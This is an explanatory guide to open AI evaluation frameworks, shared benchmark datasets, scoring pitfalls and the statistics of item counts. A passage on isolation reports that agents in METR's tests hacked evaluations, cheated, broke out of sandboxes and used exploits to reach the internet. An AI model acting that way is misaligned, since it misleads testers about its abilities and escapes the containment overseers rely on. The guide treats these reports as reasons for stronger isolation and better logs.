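# Open evaluation frameworks and shared benchmark datasets for testing frontier AI models

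## What a shared evaluation consists of and who takes part

An AI evaluation, or eval, is a test of an AI model. It consists of a set of tasks, a way of running the model on them and a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark is an eval that many people use to compare models. Companies that develop frontier models (the most capable ones at any given time), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test their own products. University groups, nonprofits, government institutes and hobbyists test them as well. Much of this outside work depends on free software that runs the tests and on test questions that volunteers wrote and gave away.

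An evaluation framework, or harness, is software that loads test items, sends them to a model, scores the answers and records the run. Many frameworks come with a registry, a shared collection of evals that users can run by name. In principle, this lets others repeat a published test with a single command.

### The parts, with three items scored by hand

bAbI is a collection of toy reasoning puzzles from 2015. One of its items, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reprints, consists of eight short facts and a question. Emily is a wolf, wolves are afraid of mice, and the question is what Emily is afraid of. The table below shortens that item, adds two invented ones on the same pattern, and supplies invented answers from a model.

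| Item | Reference answer | Model's answer | Mark by exact match | Mark by a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily is a wolf. Wolves are afraid of mice. What is Emily afraid of? | mouse | mouse | 1 | 1 |
| Omar is a cat. Cats are afraid of wolves. What is Omar afraid of? | wolf | Omar is afraid of wolves. | 0 | 1 |
| Ruth is a mouse. Mice are afraid of sheep. What is Ruth afraid of? | sheep | wolf | 0 | 0 |
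| **Aggregate score** | | | **33%** | **67%** |

An item here is a question and its reference answer. The prompt is the full text the model receives: the question plus whatever the tester adds to it, such as an instruction, a few solved examples or a list of options. An instruction to answer in one word would probably have prevented the failure in the second row. In the model call, the framework sends the prompt and settings such as the temperature (how random the choice of each word is) and gets text back.

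Some evals determine a model's answer without having it write any text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the framework supplies every candidate answer and calculates how much probability the model assigns to each by adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens (the word fragments that language models work with). The candidate with the highest total counts as the model's answer.

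The scorer turns an answer into a mark. Exact match is easy to run and repeat, but it marks the second row wrong because the model put the right animal in a sentence. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. One idea can be worded many ways, and the best tools for telling whether two wordings mean the same thing are the language models being tested. Testers work around this by making the question multiple choice, running unit tests when the answer is a program, asking another model to grade the answer, or paying human experts, who are slow and too expensive for small groups.

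The aggregate score is usually the average mark. For n items, its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the marks. In the exact-match column, s is 0.58 and n is 3, so the score is 33% with a standard error of 33 percentage points. Three items are too few for a useful estimate. With a thousand items and the same share of right answers, the standard error would be about 1.5 points.

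That figure covers only the chance involved in which items were selected. It leaves out the effects of the prompt and the choice of scorer, which doubled the score in the table. Biderman and colleagues gave the same models the same school science questions, from a benchmark named ARC, in two styles. In the first, the framework compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. In the second, the model saw lettered options and the framework compared the probabilities of the letters. Between the first style and the second, Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% to 72.4%, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%. A score depends on the items, prompt, call and scorer together, so the benchmark's name alone does not determine it.

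The wrong answer in the third row, "wolf", illustrates a problem with this bAbI task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* grouped the task's items by which models got them right. The groups followed the reference answer, with almost only "wolf" items in one and only "sheep" items in another. The task was supposed to measure deduction, but it partly measured a model's leaning towards particular animals, which an average score could not have revealed.

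### What can be open and what can be closed

At least six things in a shared evaluation can be open or closed separately, though people often speak of an "open" benchmark as if openness were one property. They are the framework code, the test items, the reference answers, the run logs (the saved prompts, answers, tool calls, settings and scores of a run), the results, and the model's weights (its parameters, which let anyone who has them run it). *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting evaluations, makes a similar division, with separate entries for the terms on datasets, prompts, code and result files, and for whether testers needed only the model's outputs, or its weights or internal activations.

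Outsiders lose a different check when an evaluation's code, answers or logs are closed. Open code let people work out why LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, had two published scores on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8. The testers had used different harnesses, as *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recounts. When a benchmark's questions are public but its answers are private, readers can see what the test covers but must submit their models' answers for marking. Open logs let a sceptic mark every answer again without paying to run the model, but they are scarce. Batzner and colleagues built a shared repository of results that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in 31 reporting formats. Averaged across those formats, only 23% of records gave the temperature and 27% gave the platform that served the model.

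Outsiders can reach a model with closed weights only through its developer's servers, and if the developer changes or withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the test. Biderman and colleagues estimate that at least hundreds of studies became impossible to reproduce when OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 in January 2024.

Publishing test items can lead to contamination. Developers train models on text from all over the web, so a question posted publicly with its answer may end up in the training data, and a model can then reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. The term also covers a model using a search tool to find the answers during the test. Contamination can happen without anyone intending it, and the average score doesn't show whether it has occurred. Outsiders seldom see the training data, so they can rarely rule it out.

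The usual defence is a held-out set, meaning test items that their author keeps from the public and from developers. Readers then have to trust whoever holds the items, because nobody else can check for ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. The secrecy is also incomplete, since running held-out items on a developer's hosted model sends them to that developer's servers. Compromises include giving vetted people access or releasing the items after a fixed embargo. Secrecy may not always make scores more informative. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of model providers, buyers, funders and a regulator. In the simulation, private items narrowed the gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers set many of the simulation's weights by hand and present the result as a hypothesis,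 which seems appropriate.

### The parties and what they want

Developers want evals to find faults early, but they also want good scores to show customers and investors. These aims can conflict, and the second affects what developers publish. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reporting was weak wherever a bad result could hurt their reputation or attract regulators' attention, with reporting scores near zero for the environment, privacy and labour.

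A contributor gives test items or a whole eval to a shared collection, usually because they want the field to measure something it has neglected, such as a language, a profession, or a failure that keeps disrupting their own work. Contributors also want credit, and Batzner and colleagues reward large contributions with co-authorship. Benchmark authors who add their own task to a popular framework can also decide how everyone else will run it.

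Groups can contribute to a shared evaluation without controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which national AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, the paper found that groups who designed a test without controlling the computing power, money and model access needed to run it were at most partially independent.

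External evaluators, the people or bodies outside the developer that test its model, want access and the freedom to publish what they find. *FLARE-AI* (2026) ranks evaluations by independence: first-party work is done in-house, second-party work is done under contract to the developer, and third-party work is done without such ties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that third parties add scale (thousands of people are willing to do it), a diversity that the companies' own staff lack, and freedom from commercial entanglement. But they also need the developer's permission, which limits their independence. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their labs with privileges like those of employees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that commitment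 and still concludes that the practice relies on the goodwill of a few companies. An evaluator who has access now has no general right to keep it.

The host stores the data and, increasingly, displays the scores. The main host is Hugging Face, a site where people publish datasets and model weights. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reported that in early 2026 the site began letting benchmark pages display their own leaderboards and automatically collect results from model pages. A host presumably wants to be the place where everyone looks for results, so it has a stronger reason to make submission easy than to check what is submitted.

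The reader of the score may be a company choosing a model, a regulator, an investor or a journalist. Dave and colleagues point out that neither buyers nor regulators can observe a model's abilities directly, and that buyers use scores as stand-ins. Readers mostly want to know whether the model will cope with cases like their own. An average over someone else's cases is only a loose guide to that, which is the best practical argument for publishing individual items and answers.

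### From a shared harness to a state-backed one

EleutherAI, a research group known for releasing open language models, built its Language Model Evaluation Harness in 2021 after its members repeatedly failed to reproduce results from other people's papers. The harness combined many existing tests in one piece of software, and anyone could contribute new ones.

BIG-bench (2022) crowdsourced its questions. Its 204 tasks came from 450 authors at 132 institutions, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Anyone could submit a task, and reviewers judged submissions on ten criteria. The organisers called it a "living benchmark" that new tasks would keep from going stale, but it still went stale. Researchers picked out 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater and named the set BIG-Bench Hard. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi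 and colleagues, 2025), which presents its replacement, reports that by early 2025 the latest models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard and developers had stopped reporting results on it.

Stanford University released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in November 2022 in response to the complaint that models were not being run on the same tests. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average model had previously been tested on 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. The team raised that to 96.0% by running 30 models from 12 organisations under standard conditions, and published every prompt and answer. The runs used about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours of graphics-processor time for open ones. In *Language Models are Changing AI*, Bommasani, Liang and Lee (2022) thank AI21 Labs, Cohere and OpenAI for credits,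 and Anthropic and Microsoft for access to closed models. Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla are missing because the team could not get access to them.

OpenAI released Evals, a framework with an open registry, alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. The developer of the model under test was now the one inviting contributions. In its GPT-4 announcement, OpenAI said it hoped Evals would become "a vehicle to share and crowdsource benchmarks" covering as wide a range of failures and hard tasks as possible. OpenAI said it already used Evals to find shortcomings in its models and catch regressions between versions, and that it wanted outsiders to report more of these problems. For a time, contributors could earn access to GPT-4, which then had a waiting list.

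As an example for contributors, OpenAI supplied a logic puzzle set of ten prompts that GPT-4 got wrong. Collecting prompts this way is useful for reporting bugs but poor for comparing models, because a test built from GPT-4's failures will make it look worse than an equally capable rival. The announcement asked for both bug reports and tests for comparing models, and contributors had to work out which purpose a given eval served.

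On 10 May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, released its Inspect framework under an open licence. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) described it as the first AI safety testing platform to be led by a state-backed body and released for wider use. It was meant for start-ups, academics, developers and other governments to use, and many have. According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Inspect has more than 240 contributors, and its companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evals. Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for safety, dropped its in-house framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR, an independent evaluator that works with several of the large developers, has built its own testing platform on Inspect.

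## Choosing an evaluation framework

A short script is enough to send three test questions to a model and count the right answers. A framework becomes worth the trouble when there are thousands of questions and a provider's server fails halfway through, or when the model has to write and run code before it can answer. Switching frameworks later is hard because everything a team has written for the first one, along with its old results, is in that framework's format.

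### Three questions in OpenAI Evals

The three animal puzzles from the previous section are small enough to follow through two frameworks. In the open-source OpenAI Evals, an eval consists of a data file and a registry entry. Contributors who use only the ready-made scoring templates don't need to write any code.

The data file uses JSONL, a format with one record per line. In the layout that OpenAI prescribes, each record has an `input` field with the messages for the model and an `ideal` field with the right answer or a list of acceptable ones. The record for the second puzzle would hold the text about Omar the cat, an instruction to answer in one word, and the answer "wolf". The registry entry is a settings file in YAML, a plain-text format:

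```yaml
fears:
  id: fears.dev.v0
  description: Three one-step deductions about what an animal fears
  metrics: [accuracy]
fears.dev.v0:
  class: evals.elsuite.basic.match:Match
  args:
    samples_jsonl: fears/samples.jsonl
```

The top part gives the eval a public name and points to its current version. The bottom part names the scoring template and the data file. If someone finds a mistake in the answers, the maintainers can add a v1 beside v0, and readers can still tell which version an old score refers to.

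To start a run, the user types `oaieval`, the name of a model and `fears`. The framework looks up the entry, loads the data and passes each input to a completion function, which is code that takes a prompt and returns an answer. The standard completion function calls an OpenAI model. Users can also write their own, which OpenAI suggests for chains of prompts and for agents, meaning models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. According to VIPS, a teaching site, a completion function can also connect the framework to Anthropic's models or to a model on the user's own machine. The rest of the framework receives only the text that the completion function returns, so the record includes an agent's intermediate steps only if the completion function saves them.

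The template then marks the answer. `Match` accepts an answer that begins with the ideal one, and `Includes` accepts an answer that contains it anywhere. If the ideal answer is "wolf", the sentence "Omar is afraid of wolves" fails both, because "wolves" doesn't contain the letters "wolf". If "wolves" is added to the list of ideal answers, `Includes` accepts the sentence, but it also accepts "Omar is afraid of everything except wolves".

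Model-graded templates handle varied wording better because a model judges the answer. OpenAI's worked example is an eval of 194 questions, each to be answered with an SQL database query. A grading model compares each query with a reference query and reasons about it before giving a verdict. The eval doesn't run the queries, and OpenAI concedes in the registry entry that the grader may reject correct SQL or accept incorrect SQL. Running both queries on a small database would settle most cases, but the framework would then need a safe place to run model-written code.

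At the end of a run, the framework prints the accuracy and the location of a temporary file containing the full record. Operating systems tend to delete temporary files, so it is sensible to set a permanent location before the first important run.

### The same three questions in Inspect

The main components of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* are datasets, solvers and scorers. The data file changes only a little. The answer field is called `target`, and the input can be plain text:

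```json
{"input": "Omar is a cat. Cats are afraid of wolves. What is Omar afraid of?", "target": ["wolf", "wolves"]}
```

A short Python program takes the place of the registry entry:

```python
from inspect_ai import Task, task
from inspect_ai.dataset import json_dataset
from inspect_ai.scorer import match
from inspect_ai.solver import generate

@task
def fears():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("fears.jsonl"),
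        solver=generate(),
        scorer=match(),
    )
```

The command `inspect eval fears.py --model openai/gpt-6-astra` runs the evaluation in `fears.py` on an OpenAI model. Changing the model name at the end sends the same questions to a model from Anthropic or Google, or to one on the tester's own computer.

The solver covers everything between the question and the final answer. Here it makes one model call. The UK AI Security Institute's introductory example, a test of whether a model can track what other people believe, chains three solvers. The first adds an instruction to reason step by step, the second calls the model, and the third has the model criticise and revise its answer. Testers can swap solvers without changing the questions, which helps them measure how much of a score comes from the prompting. But two people can also run the same questions with different solvers and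 get scores that they shouldn't compare.

Scorers with the same name can also behave differently across frameworks. By default, Inspect's `match` checks the end of the answer and ignores capitals and punctuation, so it accepts "Omar is afraid of wolves." when the correct answer is "wolves". The `Match` template in OpenAI Evals checks the beginning and rejects it. In model-graded evals, both frameworks have the model under test grade its own answers unless the user names another grader. OpenAI recommends using a different model for grading and checking its grades against human grades before running the eval at scale.

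The differences between the two frameworks grow once the model needs tools. Suppose the facts about Omar are somewhere in a file of ten thousand lines. Inspect can start a sandbox for each question, usually a container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs), and copy the file into it. The model receives the question and a description of a tool that runs commands. It calls the tool to search the file for "Omar", and Inspect runs the search inside the sandbox and returns the result. This repeats until the model answers or reaches a limit the tester set. The scorer can then mark the answer or, as in a programming test, check what the model left in the sandbox.

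Inspect has other components for agents, which let testers write rules about which tool calls need approval, plug in agents from other software, or put a human in the same sandbox to find out how well people do the task. Every run saves a log, by default in a folder named `logs`, and a viewer shows each question with its messages, tool calls and scores. Testers can also apply a new scorer to a saved log without calling the model again.

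### Frameworks with narrower purposes

EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness is best suited to open-weight models and established academic benchmarks. A task is usually a YAML file that names a public dataset, a template for turning each row into a prompt, the number of solved examples to include and a metric. The harness can either prompt the model to write an answer or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. The second method suits models that haven't been trained to follow instructions, including checkpoints saved during training, because these models often ramble when asked a question.

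That method needs probabilities from the provider, and some providers have stopped supplying them. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 3 September 2026 lists log probabilities among the features that GPT-6 Astra, released that day, does not support. A harness user can still give Astra the tasks with written answers but cannot run the probability-based version of a test on it.

Stanford's HELM is designed to compare many models on many measures at once. It splits a test into a scenario (the task and its data), an adaptation (how the prompt presents the task) and a set of metrics. Besides accuracy, the original version measured qualities such as toxicity and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. HELM makes sense for a group that wants to publish a broad comparison and can pay for it, but it is more complex than necessary for a test of fifty questions on one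 topic.

The Terminal-Bench team wrote Harbor to run its benchmark, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands in a terminal. A Harbor task is a folder with a written instruction, a recipe for building a container, a reference solution and tests. Harbor builds the container, installs an agent such as Claude Code or Codex, lets it work and then runs the tests. The score therefore reflects both the model and the agent program, and the same model may score differently with another agent program. Harbor can run many containers in parallel on rented servers.

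Hawk, the platform that METR built on Inspect, runs evaluations in the cloud at very large scale. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Hawk was released as open source between March and June 2026, and its outside users include at least one government unit. Someone testing one model on a laptop doesn't need Hawk, but a team that runs long agent tasks hundreds of times, with each run in its own sandbox, would otherwise have to build something like it.

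The AI Security Institute's Engineering Playbook describes what an organisation needs to build around Inspect, in five layers. *Evaluate* is the framework itself, and *Isolate* covers running the tests safely, with stronger containment for riskier work. *Connect* sits between researchers and model providers and lets an organisation audit calls and control costs. *Run* is the researcher's working platform, including data and computing power, and *Scale* covers hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. The playbook links to the code the institute has released, and readers can adopt individual parts. Free software covers only some of this, and somebody still has to pay for and maintain the servers, which probably matters more to a small group than any difference between the frameworks.

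| Framework | Good fit | Poor fit | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Evals (open source) | Short questions with a fixed answer | Agents that run code | OpenAI |
| Inspect | Agents with tools, models from several providers | Testers who don't write Python | UK AI Security Institute |
| Language Model Evaluation Harness | Open-weight models on academic benchmarks | Long agent tasks | EleutherAI |
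| HELM | Broad published comparisons | A quick private test | Stanford University |
| Hawk | Very many Inspect runs in the cloud | Small tests on one machine | METR |
| Harbor | Agents working in containers | Multiple-choice questions | The makers of Terminal-Bench |

### What to compare

The choice of framework depends most on the kind of task. Any of the general frameworks can test single answers, and the best reason to pick one is often that it already includes the benchmark. For agents, the options are Inspect, which can be extended with Hawk, and Harbor. An author who expects to move from questions to agents within a year should probably start with Inspect, since moving an eval later takes more work than learning some Python now.

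Developers can easily claim that a framework supports several providers, but maintaining that support takes a lot of work. The UK AI Security Institute lists connections to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and several cloud services, plus software for running models locally. Each connection can break when a provider changes its interface. GPT-6 Astra rejects custom temperature settings, according to OpenAI, and can call tools only through the Responses API, the newer of OpenAI's two main interfaces. A framework that always sends a temperature, or that only works with the older Chat Completions API, can't test Astra properly until somebody updates it. Before choosing a framework, it's useful to find out how many days it took to support the last few major models.

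Isolation matters whenever an evaluation runs code written by a model. On an ordinary computer, that code can read the tester's files, passwords and answer key. This is a practical concern with current agents. METR found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. Its catalogue of incidents covers behaviour such as breaking out of sandboxes and using exploits to reach the internet. An ordinary container shares the core of its operating system with the host machine, so it gives weaker protection than a separate virtual machine. A container is enough for testing spreadsheet formulas, but one used to test hacking skill needs further barriers around it.

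A good log lets someone who was not there work out what happened. It should record the prompts, answers, tool calls and settings, as well as the date and exact model version, and it should separate errors from failures. OpenAI's hosted Evals platform did this well. OpenAI's guide to the platform shows that its results counted failed items separately from items that hit an error. In the guide's sample result, the run lists gpt-4.1 as its model, but the usage record lists a version of GPT-4o. This is presumably a mistake in the documentation, but in a real log it would be the first thing to investigate.

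Logs need to record more with newer models. OpenAI runs checks for misalignment during some of Astra's agent work, and those checks can stop a conversation for review. An eval that tempts a model to misbehave might trigger them, and a framework that records the interruption as a wrong answer would distort the score. Dates matter too. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images, and advised customers to rerun their image evaluations. Without dates in the log, a tester can't tell whether a score came from before or after the fix.

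It can be hard to tell whether a framework is well maintained, as the open-source OpenAI Evals repository shows. According to the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, in May 2025 it had 16,057 stars, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to bookmark projects they like, and its code had last changed on 18 December 2024. By 22 November 2026 it had about 19,800 stars, and Star History's *openai/evals* showed no code changes for the week. An automated listing by Enterprise DNA says the repository was last updated on 14 April 2026, though such dates can change even when the code does not. One week without changes proves little about a mature project, and someone may well have made repairs in 2026. Most likely, the repository remains available and popular but gets little maintenance.

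Its documentation is also out of date. The example command in OpenAI's guide runs an eval on gpt-3.5-turbo, which the company scheduled for withdrawal on 23 October 2026, so the command as printed should now fail. Inspect's introduction has the same problem, with an example that uses GPT-4, which had the same withdrawal date. Outdated examples alone are weak evidence of poor maintenance. OpenAI also publishes code for tests of frontier capabilities in a separate repository, *Frontier Evals*, where each eval has its own folder, software environment and instructions. This makes a single eval easier to reproduce, but the evals lack the common interface that the 2023 registry offered.

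Whoever controls a framework decides which contributions to accept and when to stop maintaining it. OpenAI's registry, for example, doesn't accept evals with custom code, so some tests can't be added to it. When a developer controls the framework, the company whose models are being tested also sets the format of the test. Inspect's code is in a UK government account on GitHub, and its creator, JJ Allaire, founded a separate organisation, Meridian Labs. A future government could lose interest in Inspect, but the code is open, so its many users could continue with a copy. The AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and METR all now rely on Inspect, so a subtle fault in one of its scorers could cause the same error in all three evaluators' results, and their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

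### The closure of OpenAI's hosted Evals

OpenAI used the name Evals for both an open-source framework, which runs on the user's own computer, and a hosted commercial platform, which is closing. The platform had a web dashboard and an API (an interface for other programs). A user described the format of the data, chose graders and uploaded a file of test cases. OpenAI's servers then ran the test and stored the results. OpenAI opened its guide to the open-source framework by recommending the hosted platform instead.

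The service was attractive because customers had nothing to install and, as OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* explains, could test some other companies' models without a separate key. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases Evals API for systematic prompt testing* reported that, when the API launched, other companies' models had to support OpenAI's Chat Completions format. In October 2025, OpenAI promoted AgentKit, a new set of tools for building agents, partly as an alternative to "manual eval pipelines".

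An update dated 3 June 2026 on OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced that Evals would be unavailable from 30 November. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled the dashboard and API to shut down that day and existing evals to become read-only on 31 October. Customers had 180 days' notice but less time to migrate safely. The safest way to move a test is to run it in the old and new systems on the same model and compare the scores. A read-only system presumably can't start new runs, so customers would have needed to run these comparisons before 31 October, or before 23 October if their baseline was GPT-4, which OpenAI withdrew from its API that day.

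As a replacement, OpenAI (2026) recommended Promptfoo, an open-source tool that keeps each eval in a configuration file on the user's side. Under its migration guide, users copy their prompts, test cases and model settings into the new file by hand and recreate each grader as a Promptfoo rule. OpenAI warns that scores based on text similarity may differ and advises users to validate any rebuilt grader before relying on it, especially one that uses a model as judge. New runs are also separate from old ones, so a team that had tracked a score for a year would have a break in the series, and a change at the break could come from the model or from the new grader.

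In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user named cboisen looked for a button to export an eval as a ready-to-run Promptfoo file, which cboisen said the guide had promised. The only export available was a JSONL file. Another member explained that this file contains the results of a finished run but not the information needed to repeat it. The old answers are worth keeping, but producing comparable new ones also requires the prompts and graders.

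By mid-November OpenAI's schedule showed the platform as read-only, so the first stage of the closure had happened. It is less certain that the final shutdown followed. On 1 December, *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) still described it as "scheduled" for 30 November, and OpenAI's own notices all predate that day. It is safest to assume that the service has closed and that any eval stored only there is gone.

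This timetable doesn't apply to the open-source framework. People who downloaded it can keep using it whatever happens to the hosted platform, although each run still depends on a provider offering a model to test. In this case, users could still repair the open code themselves, though nothing guaranteed that it would be maintained. The easiest way for users of any hosted service to protect their work is to keep their own copies of the test cases, prompts and grading instructions from the start and to download the full answers after each run.

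### How a bad choice shows itself

Gonzales points out that a test that never ran can be harder to notice than a failed one, because the software that checks a new release may still approve it. This happens when a script treats "no failures reported" as a pass, since there are no failures to report after a hosted service closes. A simple safeguard is to make the script check that the number of scored items equals the number of items in the dataset, and block the release if it doesn't.

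Poor provider support often makes a model look weaker than it is. Thread titles on OpenAI's forum include complaints about empty messages when people used the hosted Evals with GPT-5 models and a file-search tool, and about a GPT-5 setting that users couldn't change. A scorer would mark an empty message as wrong. If a new model does much worse than its predecessor, the tester should first read twenty of its raw answers to see whether refusals, blank replies or cut-off answers caused the low score.

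Weak isolation tends to inflate an agent's score. An agent that solves a hard task in two steps may have found the answer key, and a team can confirm this only with a log of every tool call. If the team can't find those calls, it has either chosen the wrong framework for agents or connected its agent in a way that hides them.

Other problems build up slowly. A team may notice that it spends more time repairing connections to providers than writing tests, or that it is building its own sandbox when its framework already has one. Apollo Research switched to Inspect partly because it offered "features which would take us months to build ourselves", a remark quoted by the AI Security Institute. Apollo's three-month trial was a sound approach, but a smaller group can learn a good deal in an afternoon by writing one of its real evals in two frameworks, running both on the same model and reading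 every item where the scores differ. Interrupting a run on purpose also shows whether the framework resumes, starts over or counts the missing items as wrong.

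## Writing a benchmark dataset and contributing it

A framework can test a model on a thousand questions overnight, but people still have to write the questions and work out the right answers. Typically, someone notices that a model keeps failing at something, collects examples and submits them to a shared collection. A maintainer, who has authority to change the collection, decides whether to include them.

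### From one failure to an accepted eval

In spring 2023, OpenAI asked everyone who submitted an eval to fill in a long form. The eval's items had to share a theme, such as failures to reason about the physical world. A person had to be able to do the task, and GPT-4 or its predecessor GPT-3.5-Turbo had to fail at it. The right answer had to be clear or, if a model did the grading, the rubric had to be exhaustive. From 10 April, each eval also needed at least 15 good examples. The user hbVLMedia filled in the form for two small sets of mathematics and physics puzzles, and the discussion that followed is a useful guide to what reviewers look for.

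A contributor has to define the failure precisely before writing any items. If a model solving the earlier animal puzzles tends to answer "wolf" whenever the facts mention a wolf, the contributor would write items that mention a wolf but have a different right answer. But if "wolf" were never right, a model could score well just by avoiding that answer, so the set also needs some items where "wolf" is right, about as many as for each of the other animals.

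It is best to write the reference answers before running any model on the questions, because a fluent wrong answer from a model can be persuasive. A second person should then answer every item without seeing the answer key. If the two people disagree, either the key is wrong or the question is ambiguous, and the contributor should fix the item or drop it. This checking might take an hour for the animal puzzles, but for research-level physics it can take longer than writing the questions.

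Most contributors to OpenAI Evals couldn't use GPT-4, so OpenAI told them to try their items on GPT-3.5-Turbo. OpenAI staff then ran the eval on GPT-4 and would probably reject it if GPT-4 scored above 90%. A contributor could therefore spend days writing questions before learning that they were too easy. For model-graded evals, OpenAI's guide (copied in Spice AI's *build eval*) recommends that contributors label by hand the verdicts the grader should reach. The framework can then measure how often the grader matches those labels, and a result close to 1.0 is a good sign.

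To submit the eval, the contributor opens a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code repository that the maintainers can discuss and then merge or reject. For OpenAI Evals, the pull request contained the data file, the registry entry and the completed form. Contributors also had to accept OpenAI's licensing terms, and some successful contributors received access to GPT-4.

hbVLMedia's two sets had only three and five questions, so OpenAI's reviewer asked for more. The reviewer also objected to a puzzle about an ant. The ant crawls at 1 cm per second along a rubber rope that is 1 km long and stretches by another kilometre every second. Will it ever reach the end? This is a yes-or-no question, but the prompt demanded a number rounded to four decimal places, and the reference answer was "8.9 10^43421". That is the ant's travel time in years, although the item never asks for a time or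 names a unit. A model that correctly answered "yes" would have scored zero.

The prompt also required an answer without explanation, and the reviewer suggested letting the model reason first and then put its final answer in square brackets. The `Includes` template could then search for "[5]", whereas a search for "5" would also accept "15". hbVLMedia revised the eval, and OpenAI merged it on 7 June 2023.

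Few contributors got this much attention. In *Prompt to review acceptance criteria for openai/evals PRs*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user counted 462 open pull requests and complained that only a handful were getting any feedback. The post is undated, but its thread number falls between those of a thread opened on 25 March 2023 and *How long did it take you to get gpt-4 api access?* (2023), where f.paligin replied on 16 May. The count is therefore probably from that spring, when the offer of GPT-4 access was attracting submissions.

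The same user proposed that contributors ask GPT-4 to criticise a few of their items before submitting them. This could catch a vague question or a badly formatted answer. But GPT-4 could not reliably check the reference answers, because contributors were supposed to choose questions it got wrong.

OpenAI's ban on evals with custom code limited the work of reviewing submissions. In the 2023 form, OpenAI said it might lift the ban, but in later instructions it still asked people not to submit such evals. Contributors could write their own instructions for a grading model, since these need no code.

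### How many items are enough

If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. It is widest when the model gets half the items right:

| Number of items | 95% interval around a score of 50% |
|---|---|
| 15 | ±25 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 500 | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

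OpenAI's minimum of 15 items was enough to show that a failure exists but far too low to measure how common it is. It also made the 90% rule unreliable. To score above 90% on 15 items, GPT-4 had to get at least 14 right. If its true success rate on that kind of question was 80%, it would get 14 or more right about one time in six, and OpenAI would probably reject a useful eval. If its true rate was 95%, it would get 13 or fewer right about as often, and an eval that was too easy would pass the rule.

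The formula assumes that the items are independent, but fifteen puzzles that differ only in the animals' names are related. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups the 544 prompts in Google DeepMind's new benchmark of simple questions into 136 families of four related prompts. For a confidence interval, it is safer to count families than prompts. The families also show how consistent a model is. The top five models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% on a measure that requires consistent success across a family.

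Repeating the same items makes a benchmark score more precise only up to a point. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how to find that point. The tester runs 100 random items ten times each, then calculates the variance in each item's scores between runs and the variance between the items' average scores. Once the within-item variance, divided by the number of repeats, is much smaller than the between-item variance, further repeats add little and only more items will narrow the confidence interval.

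A comparison of two models needs fewer items if both models answer the same ones. Suppose that on 1,000 items model A gets 530 right and model B gets 500. If a tester treats the scores as unrelated, the difference is 3 points with an interval of ±4.4, so it could be due to chance. Abbas and colleagues prefer to calculate the difference on each item and average those differences. If A alone was right on 65 items, B alone was right on 35, and the models got the same mark on the other 900, the interval shrinks to ±2 points and A is clearly ahead. The tester needs the marks for individual items to calculate this.

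### Questions chosen because one model failed them

A test built from one model's failures, like OpenAI's ten logic puzzles, is unfair to that model no matter how many items the test has. Suppose a contributor writes 1,000 questions, and two equally good models, A and B, would each get 700 right. The contributor tries the questions only on A and keeps the 300 it fails. A scores zero on the resulting test, while B scores 50% if it fails half of those 300.

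Model A will then seem to improve when somebody runs it again, because some of its failures were bad luck. If it has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 of the 300 questions right and always fails the rest, its second score will be about 17% without any change to the model. A developer who collects an old version's failures and tries them on a new version could easily mistake this for progress.

The selection also increases the proportion of wrong reference answers. Suppose that 20 of the original 1,000 are wrong. A good model will usually give the true answer to those questions and be marked wrong, so nearly all 20 will survive the selection. Their share rises from 2% of the questions the contributor wrote to almost 7% of the test. With a stronger model the proportion is even higher, because the model fails fewer of the questions whose reference answers are correct.

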